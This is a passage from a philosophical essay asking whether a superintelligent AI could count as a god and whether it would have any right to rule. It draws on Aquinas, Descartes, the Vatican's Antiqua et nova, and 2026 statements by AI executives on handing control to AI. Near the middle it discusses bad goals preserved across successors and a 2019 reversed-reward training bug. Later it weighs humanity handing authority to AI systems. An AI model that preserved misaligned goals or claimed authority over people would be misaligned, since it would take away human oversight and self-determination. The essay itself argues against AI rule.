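| Perfectly good | Can't do wrong, by nature | Partly; it might never do wrong in fact |
| Existing of itself | Depends on nothing else | Not at all |
| Creator of everything from nothing | Made all that exists, without materials | Not at all; it could at most make worlds from what already exists |
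| Worthy of worship | Deserves complete devotion | Not by the classical standard |

A superintelligence could know far more than all people together, but Wolpert's theorems show that no mind can know everything about a universe it is inside. Its power would also be limited. Thomas Aquinas held that God's inability to make a square circle doesn't limit God's power, because a square circle is a contradiction. A machine's inability to send a signal faster than light would limit its power, because such a signal involves no contradiction.

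Classical theism holds that God's goodness could not have been otherwise, whereas a good machine might have turned out differently if its developers had trained it differently. People who lived under a machine that always acted well might care about this difference only because it gave them less reason to trust the machine to keep acting well.

The machine would come closest to the classical creator if it ran a simulated world. That world would depend on the machine at every moment, much as the real world is supposed to depend on God. But the machine would still need something to start from, whether hardware for a simulation or about 10 kilograms of false vacuum for a laboratory universe.

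Whether a self-improving machine would deserve worship is harder to judge, because people disagree about what deserves it. Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop, defined God as that than which nothing greater can be thought. If only such a being deserves worship, the machine doesn't qualify, since a greater one can always follow it, as in Steinhart's series of gods. People may worship it anyway, and the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI.

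### Why a made thing can't exist of itself

A being that exists of itself depends on nothing else, either to begin existing or to continue. A machine that people build does not exist of itself, because it depended on them to begin existing. Later gains in ability cannot change how it began. If it designs a successor, that machine also has a maker, and the same would be true of every machine in the series, even if the series never ended.

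A machine could get closer to passing the second half. If it ran its own power stations and chip factories and did its own repairs, it would no longer need people, but it would still need matter and energy.

In the third of his *Meditations*, Descartes asked whether he could have created himself. He thought it harder to make a thinking thing out of nothing than to acquire knowledge. He reasoned that if he had given himself existence, he would also have given himself every perfection he could think of. He lacked many, so he concluded that something else must have made him. A self-improving machine could give itself an enormous amount of knowledge without ever having made a thinking thing out of nothing, which Descartes considered harder.

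Time travel might let a machine build itself, but the machine would still depend on the space and time it travelled through. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain paths that lead back into their own past, though most physicists doubt that nature allows such paths.

### Gods who were born or made

Many religions have gods who would fail the classical test as badly as any machine. In Greek myth, Zeus is the son of Cronus and overthrows him, and in the *Iliad* he misses part of a battle because Hera has lulled him to sleep. In the Babylonian creation epic, the older gods make Marduk their king so that he will fight the sea goddess Tiamat, and he builds the sky and the earth from her corpse. A superintelligence could easily know more than Zeus, and might one day match Marduk in making worlds from existing material. The Mormon God Cannon has in mind also became divine by natural means.

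Gods that people make are a more awkward case. When Mesopotamian craftsmen finished a statue of a god, priests performed a ritual to bring it to life. They symbolically cut off the craftsmen's hands with a wooden blade, and the craftsmen swore that they hadn't made the statue and that a god had. So even people who built their gods' bodies apparently felt that a god shouldn't have a human maker.

Buddhist texts describe gods who are born, live for an immense time and die. In one such text, the *Brahmajala Sutta*, a being appears alone in a newly formed world and wishes for company. Others then happen to appear. He concludes that he created them, and they believe him because he was there first. Buddhists can therefore accept that such a being is a god but deny that he made the world or deserves final authority on anything.

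If "god" means only a very powerful, long-lived being, a superintelligence could qualify. But calling it a god in that sense would establish very little about what people owe it.

### What makers and creatures owe each other

Many believers think people owe God something because God made them. In *Creatures and creators*, Brecka (2025) proposes testing such beliefs by asking what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the people who made it would owe each other. He uses "AGI" and "technological singularity" to mean the same thing, so his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Creating such a system, he writes, would be the closest humanity has come to God's position as creator, and perhaps the closest it ever could. Anyone who judges the two relationships differently should be able to explain why.

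- **Worship.** If an AGI would not owe people worship for creating it, that is some evidence that people don't owe God worship simply for creating them.
- **Authority.** One tradition, which Brecka tentatively traces to John Locke, bases God's right to command on something like ownership of what God made. The same reasoning would let people own an AGI. Anyone who objects to owning a rational being then has a reason to doubt the argument in God's case.
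- **Evil.** If people would have a duty to promote the well-being of an AGI they made, it becomes harder to explain why God lets people suffer. If God has no such duty, people may have none toward an AGI.

The last comparison is the easiest to challenge. Brecka himself cites the philosopher Mark Murphy's view that a perfect being may have no reasons that *require* it to promote human well-being. A believer who accepts this can hold human makers to a stricter standard than God. That protects God from blame but makes it less clear in what sense God is good to people.

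Brecka's comparison puts people in God's place but doesn't consider what happens if the creature surpasses its makers. God is supposed to be both the maker and the greater being, but with a superintelligence, the lesser beings would have made the greater one. If creatures owe worship to whoever made them, the superintelligence should worship people. If they owe it to whoever is far more intelligent and powerful, people should worship the superintelligence. Few would accept either conclusion, so neither making a being nor surpassing it seems enough to deserve its worship.

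Parents sometimes raise a child far more gifted than themselves. The child may owe them gratitude, and they owed the child care long before it could do anything for them, but neither owes the other worship. A classical theist can agree and reply that God deserves worship for being perfectly good as well as for being the greatest being and the maker of everything. On that view, a machine's claim to worship would depend heavily on whether it was good.

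### Intelligence and goodness

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. A chess program, for example, looks for the moves with the highest score. If someone reverses the sign of the scores, the same program will search just as skillfully for the fastest way to lose.

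Researchers at OpenAI did something like this by accident in 2019. They were training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters were instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The researchers slept through the training, and when it finished, the model was producing fluent text of that kind.

More intelligence wouldn't necessarily correct such a goal. A machine with a bad goal has a reason to give its successors the same goal, because a successor with better values would be less likely to achieve it.

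Chalmers considers a reply based on Immanuel Kant's view that morality binds every rational being and that reason alone can show what it requires. If Kant was right, a machine that became more rational might also become more moral. David Hume thought that reason only serves desires that come from elsewhere. On that view, a highly intelligent machine could have any desire.

Even if Kant was right, the reply is only partly reassuring. Kantian reason includes asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, which goes beyond skill at reaching goals. The benchmarks and growth models in this debate measure only that skill, so an intelligence explosion could increase it enormously without making the machine more rational in Kant's sense. A machine might also understand perfectly what morality requires without being motivated to do it.

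The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't imply that bad goals are likely. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for behavior that people approve of, which may make decent goals much more likely than if goals were picked at random. But any goodness the machine had would then come from its training, and nobody could infer it from the machine's intelligence.

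### The Vatican's warning about idols

The Catholic Church rejects the idea of a machine god, whatever the machine can do. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. It says AI may be more seductive than older idols, which according to the Psalms "have mouths but do not speak", because AI can speak, or at least appear to. It describes AI as "a pale reflection of humanity", built by human minds and trained on human material. People who worshipped it would therefore be worshipping humanity, and would become enslaved to their own work.

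The note also quotes the biblical Book of Wisdom, which says that "no man can form a god which is like himself". According to the passage, the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he has lived and it never has.

Some of these reasons depend on what machines are like. "Pale reflection" is a poor description of AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, or of a proof that its human co-discoverer could not fully explain when he released it. The argument from life assumes that no machine could ever be conscious, which is disputed. The charge of idolatry depends on neither claim and would apply equally to a conscious superintelligence, because that too would be a made thing. But it can persuade only people who already believe in a God whose place the machine would take.

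Francis's successor, Leo XIV, wrote an encyclical (a formal letter to the Church) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. His later remarks have been about practical control. *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that "we can't just sit back". A month later, he told a Vatican gathering of AI experts that the most urgent task was to find international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

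### Whether superior intelligence gives a right to rule

Plato would probably have let a superintelligence govern if it were good and wiser than people, since he thought that those who know best should rule, just as a trained navigator should steer the ship. The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, not from having created people. By that standard, any machine too strong to resist would have a right to rule however it behaved, which is a good reason to reject the standard.

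In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued about this in public. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also mentioned a company slide from several years ago, revealed during a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

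The case for handing control to AI begins with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. By the same logic, if AI is shown to cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in February that where lives are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though AI would make better decisions.

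Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Society, Amodei wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes him accusing rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything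 different in their products".

The named leaders therefore all say they oppose rule by AI, but there is still disagreement about how much people can delegate to AI before it amounts to the same thing. A test from the philosopher Joseph Raz fits Amodei's distinction well. He held that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow it than when they decide for themselves, except where deciding for themselves matters more than deciding correctly. An AI that sets drug doses could pass this test, but one that chose a country's government would fail even if it chose well. Similarly, in the car example, being a better driver gives the AI no special claim to choose the destination.

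People could sensibly delegate one decision after another to machines and end up with few real decisions to make. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". They might keep the legal right to overrule the machines but no longer understand enough to use it.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more direct safeguard on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They see a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". If developers kept to such limits, how capable AI becomes would be partly a political choice. The limits would be hard to enforce, since a company or country that ignored them could gain an advantage over those that respected them.

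Others in the industry expect humans to hand control to AI, whether or not it has a right to rule. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. The Harvard Crimson (2026) quotes him, in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an unnamed developer at a big AI company who expects what she calls an "AI God" to rule. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. Avoiding everyone's death is a reason to submit to such a machine, but it gives the machine no more right to rule than Hobbes's irresistible power would.

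In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely applies the demand for legitimacy to the developers. He argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because "no one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance". He is guessing how people would vote, but if a superintelligence needs people's consent to govern them, its makers may also need consent before they create something that could govern without that consent.
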